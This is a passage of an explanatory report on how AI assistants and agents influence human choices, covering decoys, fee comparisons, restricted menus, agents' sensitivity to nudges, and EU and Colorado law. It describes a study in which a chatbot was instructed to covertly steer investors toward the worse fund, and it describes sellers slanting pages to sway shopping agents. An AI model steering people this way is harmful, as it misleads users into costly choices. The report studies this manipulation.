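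Seeing options together usually helps people judge attributes that are important but unfamiliar, though it can also exaggerate small differences. A manager comparing two products may care that one finishes a payroll run in three minutes and the other in four, yet never notice the extra minute after buying the slower one, because the other is no longer there for comparison.

### Decoys

A dominated option is worse than another option in at least one respect and better in none. Under the standard theory of rational choice, adding one shouldn't affect how people choose among the rest, since nobody has a reason to take it. A dominated option becomes a decoy when adding it makes the option that dominates it more attractive.

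Bogard, Reiff and colleagues (2024), in *Social inferences from choice context*, showed 402 Americans an imitation Amazon page selling two pairs of binoculars, one more powerful and the other cheaper. Some people also saw a third pair that cost more than the powerful one and magnified slightly less. With the third pair included, the share who would pick the powerful pair rose from 72 to 84 percent.

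The decoy also raised average distrust of the seller from 3.4 to 4.6 on a nine-point scale, and it raised the share of people who preferred to keep looking at other sellers from 74.5 to 83 percent. A decoy can thus help one product within a set while driving buyers away from the whole set.

That suspicion depends on readers knowing who put the options together, which is obvious on a seller's own page but not in an assistant's table. The assistant might have accurately copied the decoy from the vendor's price list. Lists that include a dominated option are common. Bogard and colleagues cite research finding that about half of firms that offer both high- and low-deductible health plans include a dominated plan. A reader who notices a pointless option in an AI-written table might blame the vendor, the assistant or nobody, and we can't tell which from the binoculars study.

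An added option can make an existing one more appealing without being dominated by it. Guo and colleagues describe how the retailer Williams-Sonoma introduced a larger, more expensive bread maker next to its existing one. Sales of the existing model increased, although its price and quality hadn't changed.

### AI advice about decoys and other traps

An assistant could in principle protect people from decoys by pointing them out. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research company that began as a government unit, tested this in August 2025. In BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), 3,793 adults in the UK and the US answered questions designed to trigger well-known biases.

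BIT randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first had no AI. The second could click to chat with "Pip", an assistant built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the third had to send Pip at least one message before answering. (BIT's summary describes the third group as seeing the advice by default.) The fourth group also had to consult Pip, but Pip was instructed to ask questions that encourage reflection instead of giving answers.

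For the decoy question, everyone imagined subscribing to a magazine. An online subscription cost $59, and a combined print and online subscription cost $125. Half of the people also saw the decoy, a print-only subscription for $125. BIT measured the decoy's effect by how many people abandoned the cheaper online option. Its regression results, which adjust for age, income and similar characteristics, imply roughly these figures.

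| Group | Chose online only, no decoy | Chose online only, with decoy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 68% | 10 points |
| Optional advice | 83% | 65% | 18 points |
| Required advice | 85% | 55% | 30 points |
| Required reflection | 81% | 64% | 17 points |

Earlier studies had found that the decoy raised the share choosing the combined subscription, but it didn't in the group without AI. The cheap option's share still fell by about ten points, so some people evidently chose the print-only subscription itself. They may have read carelessly, or liked paper and not noticed that the combined subscription added online access for free. BIT's measure therefore includes some people who chose the decoy rather than being steered by it to the combined subscription. Still, required advice clearly made the drop in the cheap option's share larger.

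BIT's trials of Pip suggest why. When there was no decoy, Pip could describe the $125 price as an "anchor" meant to distort the reader's judgement, which made the expensive subscription look like a trick. BIT considers this a misuse of the concept. When there was a decoy, Pip could identify it, explain that it pushes people towards the combined subscription, and then call that subscription the "most logical choice" on a direct comparison. The combined subscription does beat the print-only decoy, but that comparison doesn't help with the reader's real decision, which is whether print is worth another $66.

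Pip's advice moved people towards the cheap option when the decoy was absent and away from it when the decoy was present. About a third of the extra effect came from the shift among people who never saw the decoy.

On three other questions, required advice reduced the bias considerably.

| Bias | What BIT varied | Effect without AI | Effect with required advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost: sticking with something because of money already spent | Whether a club had already paid $300 or $30 for a hotel room, when a better room was free | 29 points | 16 points |
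| Outcome bias: judging a decision by its result | Whether a taxi driver's last trip on the more reliable route had gone well or badly | 32 points | 10 points |
| Anchoring: drifting towards a number seen earlier | Whether a random number shown before a question about daily US births was 100 or 50,000 | 24,000 births | 2,000 births |

Without AI, about half of the people who had paid $300 kept the worse hotel room. With required advice, about a third did.

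Unlike the magazine question, these three questions have a right answer. The free room is better whatever the club has spent, a route that makes drivers late 11 percent of the time is better than one that makes them late 15 percent of the time, and about 9,900 babies are born in the US each day. Someone who copies Pip's answers will get all three right without reasoning any better. The best magazine subscription depends on how much the reader wants a paper copy, which Pip had no information about. This could plausibly explain why the advice failed on the magazine question, though BIT didn't test it.

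The follow-up results fit this reading. BIT took the AI away and asked everyone about gym memberships, with or without a decoy, and about going to see a badly reviewed film after paying for the ticket. The biases were about as large in all four groups, so people who had consulted Pip showed no sign of having learned to avoid them, though one short session gave them little chance to learn. The version of Pip that only asked questions also didn't significantly reduce any of the three biases in the table, although it made people's answers to a pair of moral dilemmas more consistent when they saw the dilemmas in a particular order.

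Uneven dropout is the main weakness of the experiment. Without AI, 94 percent of people finished, compared with 83 percent with optional advice, 70 percent with required advice and 65 percent with required reflection. Pip, the AI, took up to ten seconds to reply, and the two groups that had to consult it took nearly ten minutes instead of six. The people who stayed may have been more patient, or more willing to follow an AI. BIT calculated that if the missing people had answered in the way most damaging to the findings, some of the results could shrink substantially or even reverse. That worst case is unlikely, but the exact figures are less reliable than they look.

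### Comparing two funds on one fee

The print-only subscription is easy to recognise as dominated because the combined one costs the same and includes more. A dominated option is much harder to recognise when the reader has to combine two attributes. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment built around such a choice.

Suppose a saver pays a fixed amount into an index fund every period, and two providers offer funds that follow the same index. Provider A charges 1 per order and takes 10 percent of the savings at the end. Provider B charges 5 per order and takes 2 percent. With x as the payment per period, the saver ends up with

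(x − order fee) × (1 − end fee) × G

G stands for how much the market multiplies the payments over the whole plan. It is the same for both providers, so only the first two factors determine which one is better. The providers tie when

(x − 1) × 0.90 = (x − 5) × 0.98

which gives x = 50.

| Payment per period | A keeps | B keeps | Better provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 39 × 0.90 = 35.1 | 35 × 0.98 = 34.3 | A |
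| 50 | 49 × 0.90 = 44.1 | 45 × 0.98 = 44.1 | Tie |
| 60 | 59 × 0.90 = 53.1 | 55 × 0.98 = 53.9 | B |

The order fee matters more for small payments because it is a larger part of them. For a saver who pays in 40, A is better in every possible market, so the saver's attitude to risk makes no difference to the choice. If the index rises 30 percent in each of six periods, A pays out about 582 and B about 569. If it falls 10 percent in each period, A pays out 148 and B 145.

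Whether B looks dominated depends on the table's columns. If the table lists both fees, each provider charges less on one of them, and the choice looks like a matter of taste. B is shown to be worse for this saver when the table has a single column for money received.

A text that compares only one fee can therefore mislead even if every sentence is true. An assistant could tell someone who pays in 60 that A charges 1 per order while B charges 5. It could tell someone who pays in 40 that A takes 10 percent at the end while B takes only 2. Both statements are true, but each makes the more expensive provider for that saver look cheaper. To notice the problem, a fact-checker would have to know how much the saver pays in and calculate the total fees.

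In the actual experiment, provider A charged 2 units per order and 9 percent at the end, while provider B charged 6 units per order and 3 percent at the end, so A was cheaper for amounts up to just under 67 units and B was cheaper above that. Participants received 100 units of play money in each of six periods and decided how much of it to invest before they saw the exact fees. They then chose a provider, in most groups after exchanging messages with an adviser.

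The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, and Greubel and colleagues randomly chose which provider it should promote. They told it to write at most three short sentences, avoid calculations unless the investor asked for one, and subtly steer anyone who wanted a recommendation toward that provider, but they gave it no specific arguments to use. When they instead asked the model neutrally for the better provider, it was right in 99 percent of 1,000 trials, so its bad advice came from its instructions rather than from calculation errors.

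Without advice, 63.7 percent of investors chose the better provider. A neutrally presented chatbot raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better provider and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one.

| Adviser | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the other |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
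| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Other participants, paid a commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial professionals, paid a commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The investors with a bank chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, could earn a bonus that depended on their choice, but they didn't know which choice would trigger it. This warning made no detectable difference. The chatbot clearly outdid the ordinary participants who worked as advisers for a commission. Its lead over the professionals was smaller, and it was also less certain because only 200 investors talked to a professional.

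People also tended to compare the providers on one fee without any prompting. Without advice, 87.7 percent of those who had invested enough for B to be better chose B. Only 28.1 percent of those who should have chosen A did so, and the rest chose B. Greubel and colleagues suggest that people may simply look for the lowest management fee (the experiment's name for the percentage taken at the end), as they might with a real fund. When a chatbot promoted A to people who should have chosen it, the share choosing A rose from 28 percent to between 74 and 86 percent. But when it promoted A to people for whom B was better, the share choosing B fell from 88 percent to about 48 percent.

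The chatbot used the fees as an argument in about 91 percent of its conversations, compared with 81 percent for the human advisers, so its lead over them didn't come from avoiding the subject. The researchers also had GPT-5 mini, the model the chatbot ran on, rate how persuasive each conversation was. It rated the chatbot's advice higher than the human advice, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results. These ratings account statistically for a good part of the chatbot's lead. They don't show which feature of the text persuaded people, and investors may also have trusted the advice more because it came from an AI.

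This study shows directly that steering can cost people money, because one of the options was measurably worse, which was not the case for the sponsored books in the bookshop experiment. But with the study's fees and returns, choosing the wrong provider cost an investor less than ten pence on average, so nobody had much reason to check the arithmetic. Someone choosing a pension fund would have more reason to check, because a small difference in annual fees compounds over thirty years into a much larger loss.

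Greubel and colleagues also ran the groups on different days, and the groups differed somewhat, for example in age and where people came from. Adjusting for such differences changed the two main effects only slightly, to a gain of 21.6 points and a loss of 30.2 points.

### The best product beside the wrong companion

In the fund experiment, the bad advice was deliberate. Guo and colleagues use a mathematical model of a market with three products of different quality to argue that an assistant can leave a buyer worse off even when it ranks the products correctly and has no stake in the outcome.

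The model starts from what a product is really worth to the buyer:

true benefit = value of a quality point × quality − price

When buyers compare two products, however, they give the less salient attribute too little weight. The salient attribute is the one on which the products differ more in proportion, measured as the difference divided by the sum. In most of the cases the model covers, that attribute is price. The buyer then acts on

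perceived benefit = δ × value of a quality point × quality − price

where δ is a number between one-half and 1. At 1 there is no distortion.

Suppose a buyer values each quality point at $10 and δ is one-half. A shop sells a premium and a basic product. Later it adds an assistant, which can also recommend a mid-range product from another seller. The assistant lists the two products with the highest true benefit. Competition has meanwhile lowered the price of the premium product from $42 to $40 and the price of the basic one from $14 to $12. (These numbers are invented to show the mechanism. In the paper, the prices follow from competition between the sellers.)

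| What the buyer sees | Quality | Price | True benefit | Perceived benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant: premium | 10 | $42 | $58 | **$8** |
| Without the assistant: basic | 4 | $14 | $26 | $6 |
| With the assistant: premium | 10 | $40 | $60 | $10 |
| With the assistant: mid-range | 8 | $28 | $52 | **$12** |

Without the assistant, the buyer chooses the premium product and gains $58. With the assistant, the buyer switches to the mid-range product and gains only $52, even though the premium product is cheaper than before, still on the list and still the best.

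The reason is that the premium product's extra cost per quality point depends on which product it is compared with. Compared with the basic product, it offers six more quality points for $28 more, or about $4.67 per point. Compared with the mid-range product, it offers two more points for $12 more, or $6 per point. This buyer's true limit is $10 per point, but it drops to $5 while price stands out. The $4.67 is just under that lower limit, and the $6 is over it.

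Guo and colleagues use the term "alignment paradox" for cases like this, where the assistant's ranking matches the buyer's interests but the purchase that follows doesn't. In this example, a list with a worse second product would have served the buyer better. At the new prices, the premium product offers six more points than the basic one for $28 more, so a buyer who saw those two would choose the premium product and gain $60. To choose lists this way, an assistant would have to predict the buyer's mistakes and plan around them. The paper leaves that design for future work.

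The paradox affects only some buyers. When the shop originally sold the premium and basic products, buyers as a group gain from the assistant whenever the model has a stable set of prices. Many pay less for what they already bought, and some move up from the basic product to the mid-range one. Buyers who delegate the choice don't compare the products themselves, so they can't make this particular mistake, but sellers may respond by raising prices.

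The model assumes that the assistant knows exactly how much each buyer values quality, that the market has three products, and that every list has two. With five products on a list, a single companion might matter less. The paper also includes no experiment with people, so it shows that such a switch could happen, but not how often it does. Researchers could test this much as they test decoys, by showing people the same premium product at the same price beside one companion or the other and recording which product they choose.

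## How influencing a choice differs from acting

A comparison can strongly steer the payroll manager, but nothing changes at the firm until the manager buys something. If the manager instead gives an AI agent the company's payment details and tells it to pick a product and sign up, the firm can end up with a contract for software that nobody there has looked at.

A direct agent action happens when an AI system changes something in the world and no further human decision comes in between. Signing the contract is a direct action, and so is sending an email or deleting a file. Influence is a change in the probability that a person makes a particular decision. For an option x, it is the difference

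influence on x = P(x | text) − P(x | baseline)

where the baseline can be another text or no text at all.

Suppose 20 of 100 managers buy B after reading a plain list of three products, and 45 of 100 similar managers buy it after reading the same list with a recommendation for B. The recommendation raises the purchase rate by 25 percentage points. At least 25 or so of the 45 buyers would not have bought B without it, but nobody can tell which ones, because all 45 orders look the same. When an AI agent places an order itself, there is no such doubt about whether it caused that particular purchase.

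| | Direct agent action | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Causal path | System, then change | Text, then a person's decision, then change |
| Power to refuse | Before handing over the task, or by stopping the agent in time | Until the person decides |
| Trace | An order, a payment or a changed file | The text, if someone kept it, but not its effect |
| Reversibility | Depends on the act: deleting a draft is easy, recovering a payment is hard | Easy before the decision, and afterwards as hard as undoing the decision |
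| Scale | Limited by the accounts and permissions people grant | Limited by the number of readers |
| Responsibility | Mostly with whoever built, ran or instructed the agent | Disputed between the reader and whoever supplied the text |

Acting and influencing a choice differ in how they bring about a change, and either can be more serious. An agent that books the wrong meeting room has acted, and somebody can fix the mistake in a minute. A chatbot that persuades ten thousand savers to choose the more expensive of two pension funds has only influenced them, but their losses could grow for decades.

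Influence also spreads more easily than action. Before an agent can act for someone, that person has to connect an account or grant a permission, whereas anyone can read a paragraph. If a company's change to a model moves one reader in a hundred from option A to option B, 10,000 out of a million readers will choose differently, and probably very few of them will notice.

### Why an omission leaves nothing to log

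A company that runs agents can log every order, payment and email. It can also log every answer, but the text won't include the options that the answer omitted. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-4o, asked which airlines have the best reputation for on-time flights, named Delta, Alaska, Hawaiian, Japan Airlines and All Nippon Airways.

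A perfect record of that exchange would contain five airlines and nothing about the rest. It wouldn't show the model dropping a sixth airline either, because that may never have happened. A model can answer without starting from a full list. If an assistant searches the web, the log of retrieved pages helps a little, since it may show that the assistant found a page about the missing option and didn't use it.

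Somebody has to choose a baseline to see the omission. Rienecker and colleagues asked GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek more than 2,000 questions on ten topics, written for nine kinds of user, such as people on a budget and people who care about sustainability. They then extracted the top five recommendations from each answer. GPT and Gemini clearly favoured American brands and places for every kind of user, while DeepSeek was more balanced. The researchers could call this favouritism only because they compared the answers with how those brands and places compete worldwide. Someone who instead compared them with the airlines an American traveller can easily book might object less.

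All this makes it hard to complain about influence. A firm that finds an unwanted order in its accounts can point to a date and an amount, but the maker of payroll product D can't point to any particular answer that should have included D, because any short list leaves most products out. The maker can only show that D appears less often, across many answers, than some baseline would predict.

### Four cases near the line

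If an assistant writes only "Buy B", it is still only influencing the manager, who can ignore the advice without penalty because the other products remain on sale. But the advice gives the manager nothing to compare B with, so the manager has to find a second option elsewhere or accept B on trust.

A pre-filled form can be either influence or direct action, and a useful test is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. Suppose the assistant drafts an order for B, with forty employees entered and the annual plan ticked. If the firm buys nothing when the manager closes the window, the draft was influence. If the software submits the order on Friday unless somebody objects, the purchase is a direct action that the manager could have vetoed, even though the form is identical.

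Even a form that waits for a click can strongly affect what people choose. Frederick Callaway and colleagues measured how defaults affect people's choices in a game that *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) later adapted for AI. Players see a table of baskets, each holding unknown numbers of several prizes, and earn points according to the basket they choose. They lose points each time they look into a cell of the table. When the game offered one basket as the default, people ended up with it about 88 percent of the time, compared with about 51 percent without the offer.

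Accepting the default can be a good choice. The default was the basket with the most prizes in total, and people earned more when the game offered it (about 175 points, against 161). A manager who accepts a well-prepared form may be better off too. But a badly prepared form looks the same, and checking it takes the effort that the form was supposed to save.

Asking for approval of a plan combines influence with action. Suppose an agent writes that it will compare payroll products, choose the best one and move the employee records across, and the manager clicks to approve. The agent's description influences the approval, and its later steps are direct action. The description can leave those steps unclear. "Move the records across" could mean only copying them, or copying them and then closing the old account. The manager can check the log afterwards to see whether the steps matched the plan,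 but the log won't show whether there was a better plan that the agent never proposed.

Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju tested how people work with plans made by language-model agents in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025). Their 248 participants used the agents for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments, with varying levels of involvement in planning and execution. The agents could work well when the plan was good and people stepped in during execution where necessary. However, plans that merely seemed plausible easily led people to misjudge how far they could trust the agent. The tasks were simulated, so people may check more carefully when their own money is at stake. Still, asking people to approve a plan with a single click seems like weak protection when a bad plan can look convincing.

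The last case is a score that the decision-maker nearly always follows. Suppose a lender's employees refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with a low credit score. An employee makes each decision, so by definition the score counts as influence, but whoever designed the score has settled almost every outcome in advance.

An employee who studies every file will still mostly agree with an accurate score, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that employees have stopped thinking. To find out, the lender could have employees record their own judgement before they see the score, or include some deliberately wrong scores and count how many they catch. The hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues gives some reason for pessimism, though it didn't include recommendations that were plainly wrong.

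### Menus that remove options

Software can also remove some options and leave the person to choose from the rest. This lies between advice and delegation. The manager can ignore an assistant's list of three products and buy a fourth, but can't pick an option that the software has disabled.

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested restricted menus with 1,600 people who played a game about fighting a forest fire. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire then spreads at random from the others. An AI trained on the game scores every burning tile, from 0 for the worst choice to 1 for the best, and the player may choose only tiles that satisfy

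score of the tile ≥ best score − ε

The number ε, between 0 and 1, sets how much freedom the player has. Suppose four tiles are burning, with scores of 1.00, 0.94, 0.80 and 0.

| ε | Tiles the player can choose | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | The AI |
| 0.1 | 1.00 and 0.94 | The player, between two close options |
| 0.25 | 1.00, 0.94 and 0.80 | The player, without the worst option |
| 1 | All four | The player |

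(The real system also adds a little randomness to the scores.) So adjusting a single setting can shift the decision from full human choice to something very close to delegation.

At the best setting, with ε around 0.1, players working with the AI did 29.65 percent better than people playing alone and 2.31 percent better than the AI playing alone. The researchers measured performance by how many tiles caught fire, so if people alone lost 50 tiles, the AI alone would lose about 36 and the two together about 35. Most of the improvement came from the AI, which was already much better than people at this game. Players apparently added a little when they chose among options that the AI rated almost equally.

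The 2 percent figure may be slightly inflated, because Straitouri and colleagues tried dozens of settings and reported the comparison for the best ones, which probably did well partly by chance. The AI was a neural network trained for this one game, not a language model, though the researchers note that a language model's ratings of possible actions could be used in the same way.

Finding the right setting took thousands of games, each with a clear score at the end. A company that wanted to restrict a payroll manager's options in the same way would have no such score to tune the menu against. The players could also see which tiles the software had ruled out, because the game showed them in a faded colour, but someone who reads three product names in a chat can't see the other ninety-seven.

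In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) studied how restricted menus feel to the people who use them. The 274 participants watched ten videos from a simulated delivery drone in trouble, for example from a low battery or strong wind. They then had seven seconds to choose an action. The software displayed six actions and, depending on the group, let participants choose from all six, four, two or only one, with the rest greyed out. The correct action was always available, except in the last round, when every action led to a crash.

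People with only one available action decided faster and more accurately than people who had a choice. This is little evidence of better judgement, because the only working button was the right one. They also felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful. The gap in felt autonomy grew from less than half a point on a seven-point scale after the first round to between about 0.7 and 1 point by the fifth, depending on the comparison group.

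Most of the loss of felt autonomy came from having only one option. People with two options did not feel clearly less autonomous than people with six. Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous also made better decisions. But they learned after each round whether they had saved the drone, so success may have made them feel more autonomous.

The group with one button could only press it or let the time run out, which counted as a failure, so it is hard to say they decided anything. Their click came between the AI's choice and the drone's movement, so a human decision technically intervened, but the AI's choice was closer to a direct action with a short delay. A designer who wants a person to have a real say should leave at least two options that work, or a way to refuse that doesn't count as a failure.

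### Agents respond to choice architecture too

When the manager delegates the purchase, the agent still has to read product pages, rankings and offers that other people arranged. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, PNAS, June 2026) used the basket game to test how agents respond to nudges, which are changes in how a choice is arranged that steer people without removing any options. The models generally responded far more strongly than people did.

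Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, gives the main figures for the fourteen models tested.

| Nudge | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| One basket offered as the default | Took it about 88% of the time | Several took it 99–100% of the time |
| A random basket suggested early | Took it 35% of the time | Many took it much more often |
| A basket suggested late | Took it 25% of the time | Some took it only 7–13% of the time |
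| A less useful row of the table made cheaper to look into | Followed the cue 57% of the time | Most followed it 83–100% of the time |

The result for defaults is the least convincing of these. People already accepted the default most of the time, so the models could not exceed them by much. Accepting it was also a good strategy, so an agent that did so without looking would have seemed like a good player. In the 2025 version of the study, which covered eight older models, four averaged about 179.5 points when offered the default, slightly more than people did.

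The random suggestion is better evidence of a weakness. People earned about 172 points when the game suggested a basket early, while the older models earned between 137 and 159. Many models seem to follow a useless cue about as readily as a helpful one. But some models ignored late suggestions that people sometimes took, so "erratic" might describe the models better than "more sensitive."

Models that used more computation for reasoning sometimes behaved more like people. According to Dolan, the researchers estimated that running agents this way could cost thirty to a hundred times as much. The newest models tested came from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 families, and later models may do better or worse.

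Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave 17 models a more realistic shopping task than choosing from a grid of baskets. Each agent had two product pages open and had to put one product in the cart. The researchers sometimes added a line under one product's name, such as "This product is a best seller!" They also had 30 people make 50 choices each between the same pairs.

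Averaged over ten such lines, the added text raised a product's chance of selection by 9.9 percentage points among people. The effect was larger for eight of the 17 models, reaching 37 points for Claude Sonnet 4, and smaller for the other nine, with almost no effect on several of them. So not every agent in this experiment was easier to nudge than a person. The differences between agents are more striking. GPT-4.1 Nano, for example, was about 89 points more likely to choose whichever product it saw first, so its user's purchases would depend almost entirely on the order of the tabs.

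When the researchers told agents that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, those recommendations had almost no effect. When they described a user who valued experts highly, the agents followed the recommendation almost every time and largely ignored price and ratings. A manager who delegates a choice to an agent therefore still influences it, but a single sentence of instructions may have a much stronger effect than the manager intended.

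Sellers have an obvious reason to write for AI agents. Frey and Ethayarajh, in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, use the term "mecha-nudging" for subtle changes in presentation that sway these agents without making the choice materially harder for people. A manager looking at the same page might see nothing wrong with it. A manager who delegates to an agent doesn't have to read a slanted list, but may never find out that it was slanted.

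### Where the law draws the line

Lawmakers and courts have to decide when influence on a decision is strong enough to count as part of it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this question in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the applicant's credit score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the details secret, and argued that it only supplied information while its customers made the decisions.

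The dispute concerned Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court held that calculating the score is itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the agency could say it hadn't decided anything and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

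The Court looked at what the score did in practice, even though a lender formally made the final decision. It didn't specify how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to an employer who relies on an AI-written assessment of each applicant, but the case was about a number, and a written assessment is harder to follow mechanically.

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including employment and credit assessment, but exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. A system can qualify if it performs only a preparatory task for a human assessment, as software that indexes or translates job applications typically would. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, which roughly means evaluating them by automatically processing their personal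 data. A tool that ranks applicants would therefore normally remain high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice.

Summaries are harder to classify. A tool that shortens a job application for a human reader also determines which facts the reader sees first, or at all. The summary may therefore affect the outcome even if writing it is called a preparatory task.

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) goes further in defining influence. It covers automated technology that "materially influences" decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. To meet that standard, the technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people, recommending a decision or constraining it.

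In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set out two possible tests for this definition. Both would presume material influence when an output ranks, scores or recommends, or when it "constrains an option set". The output must also concern the person in question, match the final decision, and either reach the decision-maker or screen what the decision-maker sees. An applicant whom the software leaves off a shortlist could therefore benefit from the presumption even if the recruiter never saw their name. None of the other rules addresses omission as directly.

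The two tests differ in how a company can escape the presumption. Suppose a loan officer reads an AI score, then spends an hour with the applicant's payslips and refuses the loan. Under the stricter test, the score still counts unless its effect was trivial, even if the payslips mattered more. A judgement that the officer wrote down before seeing the score would be good evidence for the lender. Under the looser test, the lender could cite the officer's expertise, authority and independent review of substantial other information. The stricter test fits the experimental evidence better, because people who have seen a recommendation can follow it while sincerely believing that they judged independently, as some participants in the hiring experiment seem to have done.

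Colorado also exempts tools that people use solely to summarise or present information for human review. But the department's drafts define an inference to include any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion". In Rickman's study of care records, Google's Gemma produced text describing a woman with poor mobility as independent despite her limitations. That text is arguably both a summary and a characterization, so a council in Colorado using such a tool couldn't be sure from the drafts whether the rules covered the tool.

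These rules are at different stages in early December 2026.

| Rule | When influence counts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA ruling | The lender draws strongly on an automated score | Already applies |
| Colorado's act | The output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | Duties start on January 1, 2027 |
| AI Act, listed high-risk uses | The system materially influences the outcome or profiles people | Duties start on December 2, 2027 |

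The EU postponed its start date by sixteen months. National Law Review reports that the amending regulation came into force on July 27, 2026, days before the duties would have begun, and AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator, gives the same new date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay Colorado's start date.

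None of these rules would help the payroll manager. They protect people who are subject to someone else's decision, such as borrowers and job applicants, and Colorado's act expressly excludes advertising, search and product recommendations. Most of the shopping experiments would fall outside all three. Consumer law may still apply to a misleading or manipulative answer, but that depends on how the text affects the reader, not on how much weight it carries in a decision about someone else.

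### Does the final choice make the person responsible?

Companies that offer advice often point out that the customer decides. As an argument about responsibility, this needs four premises.

1. A person who makes a decision freely, and knows enough about it, is responsible for the outcome.
2. Someone who reads AI-written advice and then chooses was free to refuse the advice.
3. That person knew enough about the choice, or could have found out.
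4. If the person who made the final choice is responsible, whoever supplied the advice isn't.

It would follow that the reader alone is responsible.

Few people would reject the first premise, though they may disagree about how much knowledge is enough. The second holds for the payroll manager, who can close the chat and buy something else. It is much weaker for a drone operator with one working button, or for an employee whose boss expects a good explanation for every decision that departs from the score. Refusing is still possible when it is difficult, but we usually blame people less for not doing something that would have required a great sacrifice.

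Omission is a problem for the third premise. The manager can question the description of B but cannot question the absence of D without knowing that D exists. Since it is common knowledge that there are more than three payroll products, a careful manager who is spending the firm's money and has time to search can fairly be expected to look for others. This argument is less persuasive when a second assistant would produce the same list.

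Repeated choices that are each reasonable can add up to an unfair pattern, as in the hiring experiment. When many recruiters make the choices, no single recruiter can see the pattern, but an employer with records of all the decisions could find it, and so could the company that supplies the recommendations. If only the person who made each final choice is responsible, nobody is responsible for the pattern as a whole.

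The fourth premise is the weakest, because one person can be responsible for a result without making another less so. A client who signs up for a bad investment has made a choice, and the adviser who recommended it may still owe compensation. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation, calls a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car designed to absorb the impact of a crash. A reader who makes the final click can end up in this position if the click shifts blame to them without giving them real power over the result.

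Sharing responsibility risks letting everybody escape it. If the reader blames the assistant, the operator blames the developer and the developer blames the training text, the injured person gets nothing. This is a good reason to give somebody clear duties, but it doesn't show that the person who made the final choice should have all of them just because that person is easy to find. Legislators can divide responsibility explicitly. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *SB26-189* (2026) set out how to allocate fault between the developers of a system and the companies that use it when someone sues for discrimination.

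A more defensible version of the argument drops the fourth premise. The manager is responsible for choosing B over A and C, and for how much effort they put into looking for other options, given the stakes. The company behind the assistant is responsible for things that only it could know or change, such as an instruction to leave out a rival's product. If the omission was an accident of training that the company had no reason to suspect, it is hard to blame anyone for the first such answer. The company has less of an excuse once an audit has shown it which options its model keeps leaving out.

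## Whether options can be presented neutrally, and when presentation is manipulation

If an audit shows that a company's assistant keeps leaving out payroll product D, the company has to decide what a fair answer would contain. The simplest suggestion is to present the options neutrally, but a familiar objection is that nobody can do this.

1. Any text of limited length names some options and not others, and puts one of them first.
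2. The selection and the order affect what readers choose.
3. So whatever text an assistant produces, it could have produced another that would have led some readers to choose differently.

The first premise holds even for a list of all hundred payroll products, since one has to be at the top. The second is a claim about people, and the evidence for it is uneven. Leaving out a product can rule it out for a reader who doesn't know the market, but being at the top of the search page made almost no difference in the bookshop experiment. So the difference between some pairs of texts will be too small to matter. Refusing to answer doesn't avoid the problem, because the manager will turn to a search engine or a colleague, and they also put some products first.

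An assistant could shuffle A, B and C for each reader so that no product gains from its position on average, though each reader would still see one product first. The list would also still leave out the other ninety-seven products. Drawing three names at random from the full hundred would treat every vendor alike but give most managers a useless list.

Some texts are still better than others, even though every summary selects from its source. If a review records one failed payroll run in twelve, a summary that reports no failures is false.

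Deliberate steering can be manipulative even when some influence is unavoidable. A surgeon has to tell a patient that 90 percent survive an operation, that 10 percent die, or both in some order, and some defenders of nudges conclude that choosing the wording on purpose can't be manipulative. The philosopher Robert Noggle replies with an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). A man on his way to a job interview rides a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people, and he deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. The accidental bumps don't excuse the deliberate one. Similarly, an assistant has to list some product first, but this doesn't excuse a company that secretly sells that position.

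### Five standards of fairness

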